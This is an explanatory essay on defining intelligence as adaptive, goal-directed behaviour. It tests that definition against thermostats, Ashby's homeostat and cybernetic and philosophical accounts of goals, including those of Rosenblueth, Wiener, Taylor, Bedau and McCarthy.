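# Defining Intelligence as Adaptive, Goal-Directed Behaviour, and Which Behaviours Count

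## What does it mean to define intelligence by behaviour?

A behavioural definition of intelligence depends only on how a system responds to its situation, not on how it works inside. Psychologists have proposed such definitions mostly for people, and engineers and computer scientists mostly for machines. Some neuroscientists now apply them to mice and cockroaches. In one family of these definitions, a system is intelligent if its behaviour adapts to reach short-term and long-term goals in an uncertain environment.

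The definition has four parts. Behaviour is what the system does. Adaptation is either the fit between that behaviour and the circumstances or the process that produces the fit, an ambiguity that causes problems later. A goal is the state or outcome, near or distant, that the behaviour is directed towards. The environment is everything outside the system that affects it and that its actions can affect. The environment is uncertain when the system cannot know in advance what will happen there.

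The exact definition "adaptive, goal-directed behaviour" has no known author. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and none matches it. Its parts do appear in the list, usually two or three together.

### Where the four parts come from

This section draws on five short definitions of intelligence. The oldest is by David Wechsler, whose tests became the standard ones for measuring IQ. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and William Salter gave a three-word definition, which Wikipedia's *Intelligence Draft* lists in a table alongside Wechsler's. *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) comes from robotics work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Fogel's *Evolving Solutions that are Competitive with Humans* comes from evolutionary computation,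 which develops programs through random variation and selection. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) condenses several psychologists' definitions into one and then turns it into a formula.

| Definition | Key wording | Parts it names |
|---|---|---|
| Wechsler | "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment" | behaviour, goals, environment |
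| Sternberg and Salter | "goal-directed adaptive behavior" | behaviour, adaptation, goals |
| Albus | "act appropriately in an uncertain environment" | behaviour, goals near and far, uncertain environment |
| Fogel | "adapt its behavior to meet its goals in a range of environments" | behaviour, adaptation, goals, several environments |
| Legg and Hutter | "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | goals, many environments |

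Wechsler's definition differs from the others because it includes thinking rationally, which happens inside a person. A definition based only on behaviour has to drop that clause or count rational thinking only as far as it shows in what the person does.

The uncertain environment comes from Albus, and so, roughly, does the pairing of short-term and long-term goals. In his full definition, success means achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal, which for living things he took to be the propagation of their genes. A subgoal is not quite the same as a short-term goal, since an ultimate goal could be due tomorrow, but in practice subgoals usually come before the ultimate goal they support. Three years later, *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design* (Albus, 1994) restated the definition without the ultimate goal, defining success simply as the achievement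 of "behavioral goals".

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out the word "adapt". In their collection, they explain that learning and adapting are implicit, because an agent needs them to succeed in a wide range of environments. The 2006 paper connects this wide range to Albus's one uncertain environment. An agent that does not fully know its environment has to cope with a range of possibilities that nobody could wholly anticipate. Since intelligence is judged across that range, a device built for any particular environment may beat an intelligent agent there, especially before the agent has had time to learn.

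The same paper supplies the usual vocabulary. The *agent* is the entity whose intelligence is in question. Its environment may be a large and complex world or as narrow as a game of tic-tac-toe. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent with no goal could perhaps be called intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would then have no observable consequences. A definition of intelligence based on behaviour therefore has to include a goal.

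### What two panels of psychologists agreed on

Psychologists have twice asked a panel of experts what intelligence is. The *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the first symposium in 1921, and Sternberg (1986) ran the second with Douglas Detterman in *What Is Intelligence?*. According to Sternberg and Kaufman's (1998) review of the field, *Human Abilities*, the 1921 experts stressed the ability to learn and the ability to adapt to the environment. The 1986 experts still considered both important and added an emphasis on metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself.

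This agreement is about emphasis, and it is looser than it sounds. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Thorndike defined intellect as the power of good responses "from the point of view of truth or fact". He was describing behaviour but did not mention adapting. Rudolf Pintner, another contributor, did put adaptation first. He defined intelligence as the ability to cope with relatively new situations, and he included ease in breaking old habits as well as in forming new ones. Two contributors' chapter titles, "Describing the Elephant" and "The Heffalump of Intelligence", suggest some weariness with defining intelligence by 1986.

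The 1921 symposium also carried an objection from the German psychologist Ernst Meumann that still applies. William Stern, who introduced the intelligence quotient, had defined intelligence as general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. Meumann objected that this definition doesn't indicate which kinds of adaptation are worth more than others. An example in Sternberg and Kaufman illustrates the problem. In a village in rural Kenya, many children have parasitic infections, and traditional medicine offers hundreds of herbal remedies, of which a few seem to work. Children who learn to treat themselves with these herbs have an adaptive advantage there, but the same knowledge would be irrelevant in a Western city. Skilled children in both places adapt to their environment, but they need completely different skills to do so.

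### Two senses of "adaptive"

In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Colvin largely accepted the definition of intelligence as mental adaptability to environment, but he found it too broad because it includes instincts as well as what an animal has learned from experience.

In the *learning sense*, a system is adaptive if it changes its later behaviour in response to earlier experience. In the *fitness sense*, behaviour is adaptive if it helps an organism or species to survive and flourish, whether or not the organism learned it. Behaviour is often adaptive in both senses, as when a child learns which herb settles a stomach ache.

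An inherited reflex can be adaptive in the fitness sense without being adaptive in the learning sense. For example, a beetle might have a reflex, present from hatching, to drop from its leaf whenever a shadow passes over it. The reflex saves it from birds, but nothing that happens in the beetle's life ever changes the reflex. Behaviour can also be adaptive only in the learning sense. Someone who takes up chess problems changes their behaviour with practice, but probably doesn't live any longer as a result.

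*A General Theory of Intelligence* gives a more exact criterion for the learning sense. By this criterion, an adaptive system does not pair inputs with outputs in a fixed way, because it may solve the same problem differently depending on when the problem comes in its experience. The beetle does not meet the criterion, since a shadow makes it drop on its first day and on its last. The criterion is not sufficient, because a worn spring also responds differently on its thousandth use, but it does separate learning from a reflex that never changes.

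So is the beetle's drop intelligent? People whose definitions look nearly alike disagree:

- Colvin would answer no. He settled on the capacity to learn as the most helpful way to think about intelligence, and was happy to include animals that learn only by trial and error.
- Albus would answer yes. He held that a system needs learning only to become more intelligent, and that many creatures behave intelligently by instinct without having learned anything.
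- Fogel would credit somebody else. Of tricks such as mimicry, poison and camouflage colouring he wrote that no single individual invented them, and that the intelligent organism in these cases is the evolving line of individuals. On that view the beetle's ancestry adapted and the beetle merely inherited the result.

Scientists still disagree about how closely intelligence is tied to adaptation. *How do you define intelligence in the context of behaviour?* (Cashin-Garbutt and Kim, 2023) collects answers to its title question from thirteen neuroscientists. Dmitriy Aronov of Columbia University said he prefers to think about adaptation, and that humans and other animals are equally intelligent because they are equally good at survival. Gilles Laurent of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research said camouflage is clearly adaptive and complex in its execution, but probably not intelligent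 in the usual sense.

Aronov's answer is consistent but has drawbacks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth, and they give this as a reason to look for a different measure. If every surviving species counts as intelligent, the word means little more than "not extinct", and the test can't be applied to a machine that neither breeds nor dies. The fitness sense therefore seems too weak to define intelligence on its own. Albus's bees and squirrels make it harder to decide whether the learning sense is strictly necessary.

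### Why behaviour at all

One reason to define intelligence by behaviour is that we can observe it. Ilana Witten of Princeton University, another neuroscientist Cashin-Garbutt and Kim interviewed, said that behaviour is the only readout anyone has of an internal mental state, including intelligence. A definition based on hidden faculties would still have to rely on behaviour as evidence.

The other motive is to cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots without favouring any of them in advance, so Legg and Hutter don't tie their definition to particular senses, goals or hardware. Lists of mental abilities have tended to go out of date. Feats of memory and arithmetic once looked like hallmarks of human intelligence, and some intelligence tests include them, but they are trivial for a machine. A definition based on success at goals avoids this problem because it doesn't name any particular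 ability.

Defining intelligence by behaviour does not guarantee neutrality, though. The Turing test is also based only on behaviour. A machine passes if an interrogator, exchanging typed messages with it, mistakes it for a person. The test therefore measures how well the machine resembles a human, and an able but alien system would fail. Fogel objects to the test for a different reason, which draws on the parlour game Turing based it on, where a man tries to pass for a woman. Fogel argues that fooling people into thinking a computer is intelligent does not make it intelligent, just as fooling the interrogator does not make the man a woman.

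These definitions are neutral mainly because they measure success against a goal instead of against a human model, but the tests used to apply them may not be neutral. Legg and Hutter point out that rats learn some relationships far more easily through smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who tests them only with pictures will underrate them. The experimenter also cannot tell the rat what the goal is, and usually rewards it with food instead. A rat that has not worked out what the task is may then get the same score as one that cannot solve it.

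### A strict definition or a working one

How much an odd case matters depends on what the definition is for. A *strict definition* states conditions that all intelligent systems and nothing else meet, so one clear counterexample refutes it. An *operational characterisation* ties a word to something researchers can observe so that they can proceed with their work, and its users accept that it may misclassify odd cases.

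The most notorious example of the second kind is Boring's statement, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is what the intelligence tests test. Sternberg and Kaufman call this empty and circular, and an EBSCO encyclopedia article calls it "semifacetious". These criticisms are fair if it is read as a strict definition, and Terman had already warned, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921), against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale. But the charge of circularity mostly misses Boring's purpose, because he did not offer it as a strict definition. He called it narrow, wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word, and meant it to hold only until further observation allowed them to extend it. He then immediately began to extend it himself. People keep roughly the same rank from one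 intelligence test to the next, and from this and similar correlations he argued that the tests share a common factor, something like power in physics, which the special abilities draw on.

The definitions in the table vary in the same way. Legg and Hutter quote the strictest wording, Fogel's from 1995, under which any system "can be said to be intelligent" if it adapts its behaviour to reach its goals in a variety of settings. Albus defines the term for the purposes of his paper. Legg and Hutter call theirs an informal working definition and doubt that any one definition could be objectively correct. If a trivial gadget meets Fogel's conditions, either the gadget is intelligent or the definition is wrong. Under the other two definitions, the gadget may just be an awkward borderline case.

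A working definition can tolerate rare exceptions, but if it wrongly counts some of the most common devices in engineering as intelligent, it fails to separate the things people wanted it to separate. The four parts of this definition may be too easy to satisfy. Almost anything with a sensor and a motor has behaviour. If a fitting response is enough for adaptation, organisms with no nervous system qualify. The essay *What is intelligence?* makes this point about bacteria and concludes that adaptive behaviour alone does not seem to be enough. Nearly every real environment is uncertain to some degree. Legg and Hutter observe that their agent-environment framework, with the terms renamed, is the one control engineers use for a controller and the system it controls. Albus accepted that such devices would qualify, and wanted a definition that covered machines from the thermostat up.

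## Why does a thermostat seem to fit the definition?

A thermostat is a control system, which is a device that measures a quantity and acts to keep it near a chosen value, called the set point. People built such devices long before there was a theory of them. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces them to a water clock designed in the third century BC by Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, and explains his mechanism by comparing it to a modern toilet tank. After a flush, a float in the tank sinks with the water and opens a valve. As the tank refills, the float rises and closes the valve. The water level moves the float, which changes the water level through the valve. Engineers call this circle a feedback loop.

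The feedback in the tank is negative because the valve shrinks the gap between the actual water level and the right one. Only negative feedback can hold a quantity steady by itself, since positive feedback widens the gap. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, for example, it picks up a faint sound, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until the sound becomes a howl.

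A thermostat has the same loop with different parts. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) divides the thermostat into a sensor that measures the room's temperature, a comparator that subtracts this from the set point, and an output that turns the difference into heat. The loop closes outside the device, where the heat changes the room temperature that the sensor measures next.

### A heater that responds to the present gap

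A small model shows what this arrangement can and can't do. Let T be the room's temperature in degrees Celsius, let time run in hours, and let the set point be 20. The room obeys

dT/dt = −0.1 (T − outdoor temperature) + heating

The left side is the rate at which the room warms. The first term on the right is heat escaping through the walls: every hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between indoors and outdoors. The simplest controller makes the heating proportional to the gap:

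heating = 0.9 (20 − T)

When T is above 20 the heating is negative, so assume that the unit can also cool.

The room stops changing when heat comes in as fast as it escapes. Setting dT/dt to zero and solving for T gives

T = 18 + 0.1 × outdoor temperature

The room settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside, and at 17 when it is −10. This is good control in one respect, because a ten-degree drop outdoors lowers the room's temperature by only one degree, whereas it would eventually cool an unheated room by ten. The room also settles ten times faster than it would without the controller.

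But the room never reaches 20 in cold weather, because the heating depends on the gap between the room's temperature and 20. To hold the room at 18 in freezing weather, the heater must replace 1.8 degrees an hour, and it produces that much only when the room is 2 degrees too cold. If the gap closed, the heating would stop and the room would cool again. A stronger response makes the gap smaller but doesn't remove it. Replacing 0.9 in the formula with 9.9 would bring the room to 19.8 in freezing weather, though in a real house, delays tend to make the temperature swing back and forth when the response is very strong.

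The householder could also turn the dial up to about 22.2, which makes the room settle at 20 when it is 0 outside. At −10 outside, though, the room would settle at 19. And if a window began to leak, so that heat escaped a fifth faster, the room would settle at 19.6 even at 0 outside. MIT's *Integral Feedback* notes that, in general, an adjustment calculated in advance from a model of the system leaves a persistent error whenever the model is wrong.

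(Most household thermostats just switch a heater on and off. As the British psychiatrist Ashby observed in *Design for a Brain* (1952), many of them settle into a small regular oscillation near the set temperature. The proportional version is easier to calculate with.)

### A heater that also responds to past gaps

The cure is to give the controller a running total of the gap. If the room is 2 degrees too cold for three hours, the total grows by 6 degree-hours. If the room is too warm, the total shrinks. The controller now adds a share of this total to its response:

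heating = 0.9 (20 − T) + 0.2 × total

Engineers call the new term integral control. The temperature can now settle only at 20, because the total keeps growing while T is below 20, which increases the heating, and keeps shrinking while T is above 20. When T settles at 20, the 0.9 term contributes nothing and the total supplies all the heat the room needs.

| Outdoor temperature | Room, simple controller | Heating | Room, with running total | Heating | Total |
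|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 18 | 1.8 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| −10 | 17 | 2.7 | 20 | 3 | 15 |

Suppose the room is steady at 20 degrees with 0 degrees outside, and the outdoor temperature suddenly falls to −10. The room cools to about 19.2 over the next two hours, then recovers, and is within a tenth of a degree of 20 after twelve hours. The shortfall adds up to 5 degree-hours in all, which raises the total from 10 to 15.

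The controller has no outdoor sensor, but the weather affects its total through the room temperature. Once the room has settled, anyone who knew how fast the house loses heat could work out the outdoor temperature, which is 20 minus twice the total. The total is only a crude indicator of the weather, since a leaking window would raise it just as colder weather does. This doesn't matter for holding the room at 20, because the extra heat needed is the same whatever the cause.

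According to lecture slides from Stanford, a constant disturbance has no lasting effect on the controlled quantity under integral action, provided that the loop is stable. If the outdoor temperature instead fell steadily by one degree an hour, the running total of the error would always lag behind and the room would stay half a degree too cold. The heater also needs enough power. If it is already at full power and the room is still cold, the total keeps growing without adding any heat, and when milder weather comes the room overheats until the total has run down.

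The controller needs the 0.9 term as well as the running total. Lessard's *PI control* shows that integral control alone removes the lasting error but responds slowly and oscillates. In this room, a controller with only the running total would make the temperature swing above and below 20 in a cycle of about fourteen hours, and the swings would take days to die away.

### How far each controller meets the four parts

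Behaviour is the easy part. Both controllers heat more or less in response to their situation.

The environment is uncertain for both, since neither can predict the weather or when somebody will open a door. Yin points out that a thermostat does not need to sense the causes of a disturbance, such as a fire in the bedroom or snow on the roof, because it senses their combined effect on the temperature. The weakness is that its control of the room depends on one measurement. If a lamp beside the sensor warms it by 3 degrees, the controller with the running total will hold the rest of the room at exactly 17 degrees.

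Each controller also has something that looks like a goal, a room at 20 degrees. The simple controller usually misses it by a degree or two, and the other one reaches it. Ashby called thermostats "goal-seeking", but he used the term broadly enough to include a pendulum, which always swings back towards its centre. The pairing of short-term and long-term goals fits less well, because neither controller ever lets the room get colder now so that it can be warmer later. One could say that the 0.9 term deals with the gap now and the running total with gaps that last for hours, or that a thermostat aims at 20 degrees both tonight and in March, but in each case it is the same goal over a longer period.

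The remaining requirement is adaptation. In the fitness sense, the thermostat's behaviour helps its owner survive, rather than the thermostat itself. Ashby counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an organism's essential variables, such as body temperature and blood pressure, within the limits that the organism can survive. He showed that the parts of a house, including its stoves, do this for the people inside. A thermostat does the same, as part of its owner's adaptation.

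In the learning sense, the simple controller fails for the same reason as the beetle that drops from its leaf at every shadow. It gives the same response to the same temperature on its first day and its last. The controller with the running total is different. With the room at exactly 20 it produces 2 units of heat after a spell of freezing weather and 3 after a spell at −10. The same measurement leads to different behaviour, depending on what happened before, so this controller passes the test of *A General Theory of Intelligence* that the beetle failed. It also seems to meet a more recent wording. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, a philosopher's attempt at a characterisation that all the sciences of intelligence could share, calls behaviour adaptive if it changes "appropriately in light of previous interactions with the world". The running total is a record of previous interactions,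 and the change it brings about is the appropriate one. (Coelho Mollo asks for three other features too, so the thermostat has not met his whole characterisation.)

Yin claims that no function relates a thermostat's input to its output. This is wrong for the simple controller, whose heating is always 0.9 times the gap, but right for the controller with the running total, since the table shows three different amounts of heating for the same room temperature.

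Still, the controller only arguably meets the "adaptive" part of the definition. Once the cold spell ends and the total returns to 10, the controller retains nothing from the episode. If an identical cold spell arrives a week later, the room will again cool to 19.2 and take just as long to recover. A person who had lived through the first might light the stove earlier the second time. The controller's behaviour depends on its history, but it does not improve with practice, and improving with practice is a large part of what people usually mean by learning.

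### Ashby's homeostat

The numbers 0.9 and 0.2 never change in the example, so neither controller can correct one kind of fault. If an electrician reconnects the unit the wrong way round, it cools when it should heat, and the feedback becomes positive. A small gap then grows, soon nearly tripling every hour, until the unit reaches the limit of its power. The running total makes the problem worse because it keeps adding to a response in the wrong direction.

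Ashby wanted a machine that could recover from faults like this one. He distinguished two processes, both called adaptation. In the first, an existing mechanism goes into action, as when a person steps into the cold and begins to shiver. In the second, a new mechanism develops, as when a species evolves the shivering response or a kitten that has blundered into a fire learns to sit at a comfortable distance. A thermostat is capable only of the first. Ashby was trying to work out how a machine could do what the kitten does without anyone specifying the new mechanism.

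Ashby's answer was the homeostat, which he had built by March 1948, according to the British Library (2016). His *Design for a Brain* describes the machine, which has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and has to keep the angles of the four magnets steady. Each unit sends out a current that depends on how far its magnet has tilted, and this current pushes on the other three magnets. Settings inside the units determine how strongly each current acts and in which direction. With some settings, a magnet pushed aside returns to the centre, but with others the magnets swing further and further out.

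So far this is an ordinary feedback system with many loops, but Ashby also put a stepping switch in each unit. Each of the switch's twenty-five positions gives the unit different settings, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet tilts past about 45 degrees, its switch steps through the positions until the magnet comes back. The four switches allow 390,625 combinations, and the homeostat stops switching at the first one it reaches that keeps every magnet from tilting too far.

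Ashby tested it by doing what the careless electrician did. He ran a single unit that fed its output back into itself, and reversed the connection. The magnet became unstable, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He then joined two units and reversed the first's effect on the second, and the switch compensated by reversing the second's effect on the first. He also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine, such as tying two magnets together with a glass fibre so that they had to move as a pair. The machine became unstable and stepped through new settings until it found a stable one. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because that setting was stable only with the fibre in place.

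Each of these records shows one run, so they establish that the homeostat can recover and not how reliably it does so. Ashby drew the contrast with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary one to the ailerons in reverse, it will respond to a small roll by rolling the aircraft further, and will persist until the crash. A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake only until the roll became large enough to trigger its switches. (Ashby granted that his machine was not well suited to flying.)

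The homeostat therefore adapts in a stronger sense than either thermostat, because experience changes its rule for responding as well as its response. It is still a simple device, since it searches blindly and keeps no record of settings that worked. If an old fault returns, it has to search again.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a scale in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. Systems at the lowest level have no memory, so their output depends only on the present input. Systems at the next level have a memory and a fixed rule for using it, and systems at the level above that change the rule through their own activity. The simple controller, the controller with a running total and the homeostat seem to fit these levels in that order. Kagan and colleagues offer the scale for agency, not intelligence, and only as a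 necessary condition. Thermostats are also hard to place on it, because the paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" at the lowest level and "Bang Bang" thermostats, another name for the on/off kind, one level up. Perhaps "Bang Bang" here refers to models that switch on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, which need a memory of whether the heat is already on.

### The argument against the definition

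The case against the behavioural definition can now be put as an argument. It uses the thermostat with the running total.

1. A system is intelligent if its behaviour adapts so as to reach short-term and long-term goals in an uncertain environment.
2. The thermostat has a goal, which is a room at 20 degrees.
3. It has this goal for the next hour and for the whole winter, so the goal is both short-term and long-term.
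4. Its environment is uncertain.
5. Its behaviour adapts so as to reach the goal, because its heating changes in the light of earlier gaps and the change brings the room to 20 degrees.
6. Therefore the thermostat is intelligent.
7. But no thermostat is intelligent.

The first five statements together imply the sixth, which contradicts the seventh. Avoiding the contradiction therefore requires rejecting or amending at least one statement other than the sixth. Replacing the thermostat with the homeostat makes the claim about adaptation harder to deny, but probably makes the last statement a little less obvious.

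The last statement rests on intuition. Kagan and colleagues write that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, but they cite no survey. Most people would probably not want to call it intelligent either. A defender of the definition cannot easily dismiss the thermostat as a rare exception, because the Stanford slides describe the combination of a proportional term and a running total as widely used in industry. If the argument works for the thermostat, it also works for a very large number of machines.

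There are six main ways to respond:

- Accept the result. On what Coelho Mollo calls the liberal view, most or all biological and artificial systems are intelligent, many of them only slightly, and a thermostat is near the bottom of the range. Albus was content with this. Greer (2026), in *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence*, goes further and counts a single if-then-else statement in a computer program as intelligent if it behaves as it should. He even allows that a rock might have a very small amount of intelligence. Some AI researchers are just as liberal about agency: *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) cites a classification by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in which the thermostat is a standard example of the most basic kind of agent.
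- Tighten "goal", so that holding a set point is not enough. Yin calls the thermostat a "teleological machine" but adds that its user chooses the temperature, whereas an organism's reference values are its own. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) denies that a thermostat is an agent on the ground that it only compares the temperature with its set point and does not appraise what the difference signifies. On the other side are the cyberneticists who in 1943 explained purpose by negative feedback, and John McCarthy, who was prepared to ascribe beliefs to thermostats.
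- Demand learning, in a sense that a running total does not satisfy. The neuroscientist Loren Frank, whom the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Intelligence is a very difficult concept and many people have different definitions* quotes, associates intelligent behaviour with using past experience to predict and choose, in a way that goes beyond simple stimulus and response. A defender who takes this line has to say how much more than the running total is needed, and whether the homeostat has it.
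- Demand long horizons. "Long-term goal" would then have to mean more than one short-term goal that lasts all winter. It might require a system to accept a loss now for the sake of a gain later, or to work through a series of steps that are of no use until the last one is complete.
- Demand breadth. The thermostat does one job with one kind of measurement, and the definition could require success in many different tasks and circumstances. Coelho Mollo takes this route and excludes systems that behave appropriately in only one kind of task, such as recognising objects. The first statement of the argument would then need an extra condition, which the wordings of Fogel and of Legg and Hutter already contain in some form.
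- Look inside. One could decide that behaviour is not enough and that intelligence also depends on the process that produces it. Kagan and colleagues draw this lesson from the thermostat in the case of agency, because they think that outward behaviour can easily mislead an observer about what is happening internally. Applied to intelligence, this response gives up the idea of a purely behavioural definition.

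## When does a system have a goal?

The simplest way to defend the definition would be to deny that a thermostat has a goal. This would require an account of goals that excludes thermostats but includes mice. Some accounts define goals by the pattern of a system's behaviour, and others by whether an observer gains anything from describing the system in terms of goals.

### Purpose as correction of error

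During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, which reduces the gap between the actual state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth developed this idea into a classification of all behaviour.

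Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, consider only what goes into an object and what comes out, not what is inside it. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, then narrow this class in four steps. They never mention thermostats, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Division | What decides it | Their examples | Thermostat with its heater |
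|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy for its output | A thrown object and a soaring bird are passive | Active |
| Purposeful or random | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, a roulette wheel is not | Purposeful |
| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way | A snake's strike is too fast for correction | With feedback |
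| Predictive or not | Whether the behaviour extrapolates | A cat runs to where the mouse will be, an amoeba just follows its source | Not predictive |

The first step could exclude the thermostat if we count only the control unit on the wall, which just switches energy supplied by something else. The thermostat passes once we also count the heater as part of it.

The second step excludes some machines that people use for a purpose. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that it is purposeful, because its movement has no specific final condition. They also exclude guns, because a gun can be fired at random. By contrast, they say that a torpedo that steers by signals from its target has an intrinsic purpose. The thermostat seems to belong with the torpedo, since the difference between the actual and set temperatures controls its heating.

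A thermostat belongs in the same class as the amoeba. An engineer could move it into the cat's class by adding a term for how fast the temperature is changing, which serves as a crude forecast. Industrial controllers commonly include such a term.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" was a weak point, and called their definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because they found it useful. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses the purpose without choosing each muscle movement. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, swing the glass more and more widely as it nears the mouth, much as a machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested from this comparison that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind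 of feedback.

### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that under them even a static object "behaves" if the things around it are moving. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without implicitly relying on human purposes. A thermostat brings the room to 20 degrees, but it also burns gas and wears out its switch. We call only the first its goal, and Taylor would suspect that we do so because we know why people buy thermostats.

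Taylor's paper appeared in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, together with a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, and his rejoinder. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their best example, a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sensors and controls were steering.

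Rózsahegyi's (1969) Hungarian study of the dispute, *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, explains how Rosenblueth and Wiener's view deals with a wall clock that stops at eleven o'clock. The hands' final position is not the clock's goal, because it has nothing to do with how the clock ran before it stopped. By contrast, a torpedo that homes in on sound is guided by the source throughout its movement. Rosenblueth and Wiener considered the designer's purposes irrelevant in such a case.

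This answers the stopped clock but leaves a difficulty that Rózsahegyi takes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. A final state comes after the behaviour that leads to it, so it cannot send signals that guide that behaviour. Whatever sends the signals must exist throughout the behaviour, like the rabbit that a mechanical dog chases. On a cold morning, however, the room is not yet at 20 degrees, so that state cannot send signals to the thermostat. Only the cold room and the set point on the dial exist, and the set point is part of the device, which the purely external method was supposed to leave out.

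Rózsahegyi concludes that an automatic device has goals only as part of human activity, since the final state exists beforehand in somebody's mind. She grants that serving human purposes is not enough to give a device a goal, because a hunting rifle serves them too, and it works the same way whether or not there is an animal in front of it. On her view, a thermostat can differ from the rifle in an important way, because it responds to the room, and still get its goal from the householder.

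Taylor went further and tied purpose to desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him may have believed it would hold him even if he had never thought about it. This requirement seems to exclude the thermostat, provided no one attributes beliefs to it.

### The marble in the bowl

Other philosophers tried to make the behavioural account more precise. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* reviews Ernest Nagel's version, which has two conditions. Behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to stop it from reaching the goal. The system that keeps water at about 90 per cent of a mammal's blood meets both conditions. If the proportion of water rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles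 change how fast they release it.

Unfortunately, a marble in a bowl meets them too. It rolls to the bottom from any side, and rolls back if someone pushes it away. A pendulum that friction brings to rest does much the same. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem, and he goes through a series of attempts to solve it:

- Require at least two independent variables to govern the system. This excludes the simple marble and pendulum, but a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its length depends on the local temperature as well as gravity acting on the bob.
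- Require two independent restoring forces. A steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it has two, and adding a magnet surely doesn't give a pendulum a goal.
- Require the restoring forces to be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, which each respond separately to the blood.
- Require the balance between disturbance and correction to come from the system's own structure. A steam engine loses its steady speed if someone disconnects the governor that regulates it. But a marble also stops returning to the centre if someone smashes the bowl.

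Nagel himself recognised that if we accept that marbles have goals, the term "goal-directed" would apply to almost every process and distinguish nothing. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it describes goals without reference to value.

He also notices a problem with faulty systems. If the goal is the state that a system keeps returning to, a malfunctioning system never misses its goal and just has a different one. For example, the simple thermostat from the previous section, with its dial at 20, holds the room at 18 in freezing weather and at 17 when it is −10 outside. An observer who identified the goal by watching where the temperature settled would report a different goal each time. To say that the thermostat aims at 20 and falls short, the observer needs other information, such as the number on the dial or the temperature at which the heating would stop.

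### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He doesn't give it beliefs about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, its own beliefs or even whether the heat is on.

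McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to study thermostats, and that he defended them partly as a provocation. His serious reasons concern more complicated machines. Even with a full listing of a computer program, an engineer usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow. By describing the program in terms of beliefs and goals, the engineer can summarise what is known about its state, make general predictions that no finite number of simulations would establish, and understand the program more easily than from the listing. These descriptions may also be closer to what the designer had in mind, which helps in finding faults. Sometimes the clearest way to distinguish two programs is to say that they believe different things.

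McCarthy applied this idea to a fault in his own heating system. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed they were too cold, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. Ascribing beliefs to the thermostats gave him two sensible places to look, but neither thermostat was mistaken. A stuck valve was preventing the downstairs controller from turning off the flow.

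On McCarthy's account, a system's beliefs should be reasonably consistent, arise from observation or from earlier beliefs, and lead to actions that serve the system's goals. He also prefers the smallest set of beliefs that explains the behaviour, so he ascribes none to a stone that never does anything. He sees a small benefit in ascribing beliefs to thermostats, because the same three beliefs describe them all even though they measure temperature by many different mechanisms.

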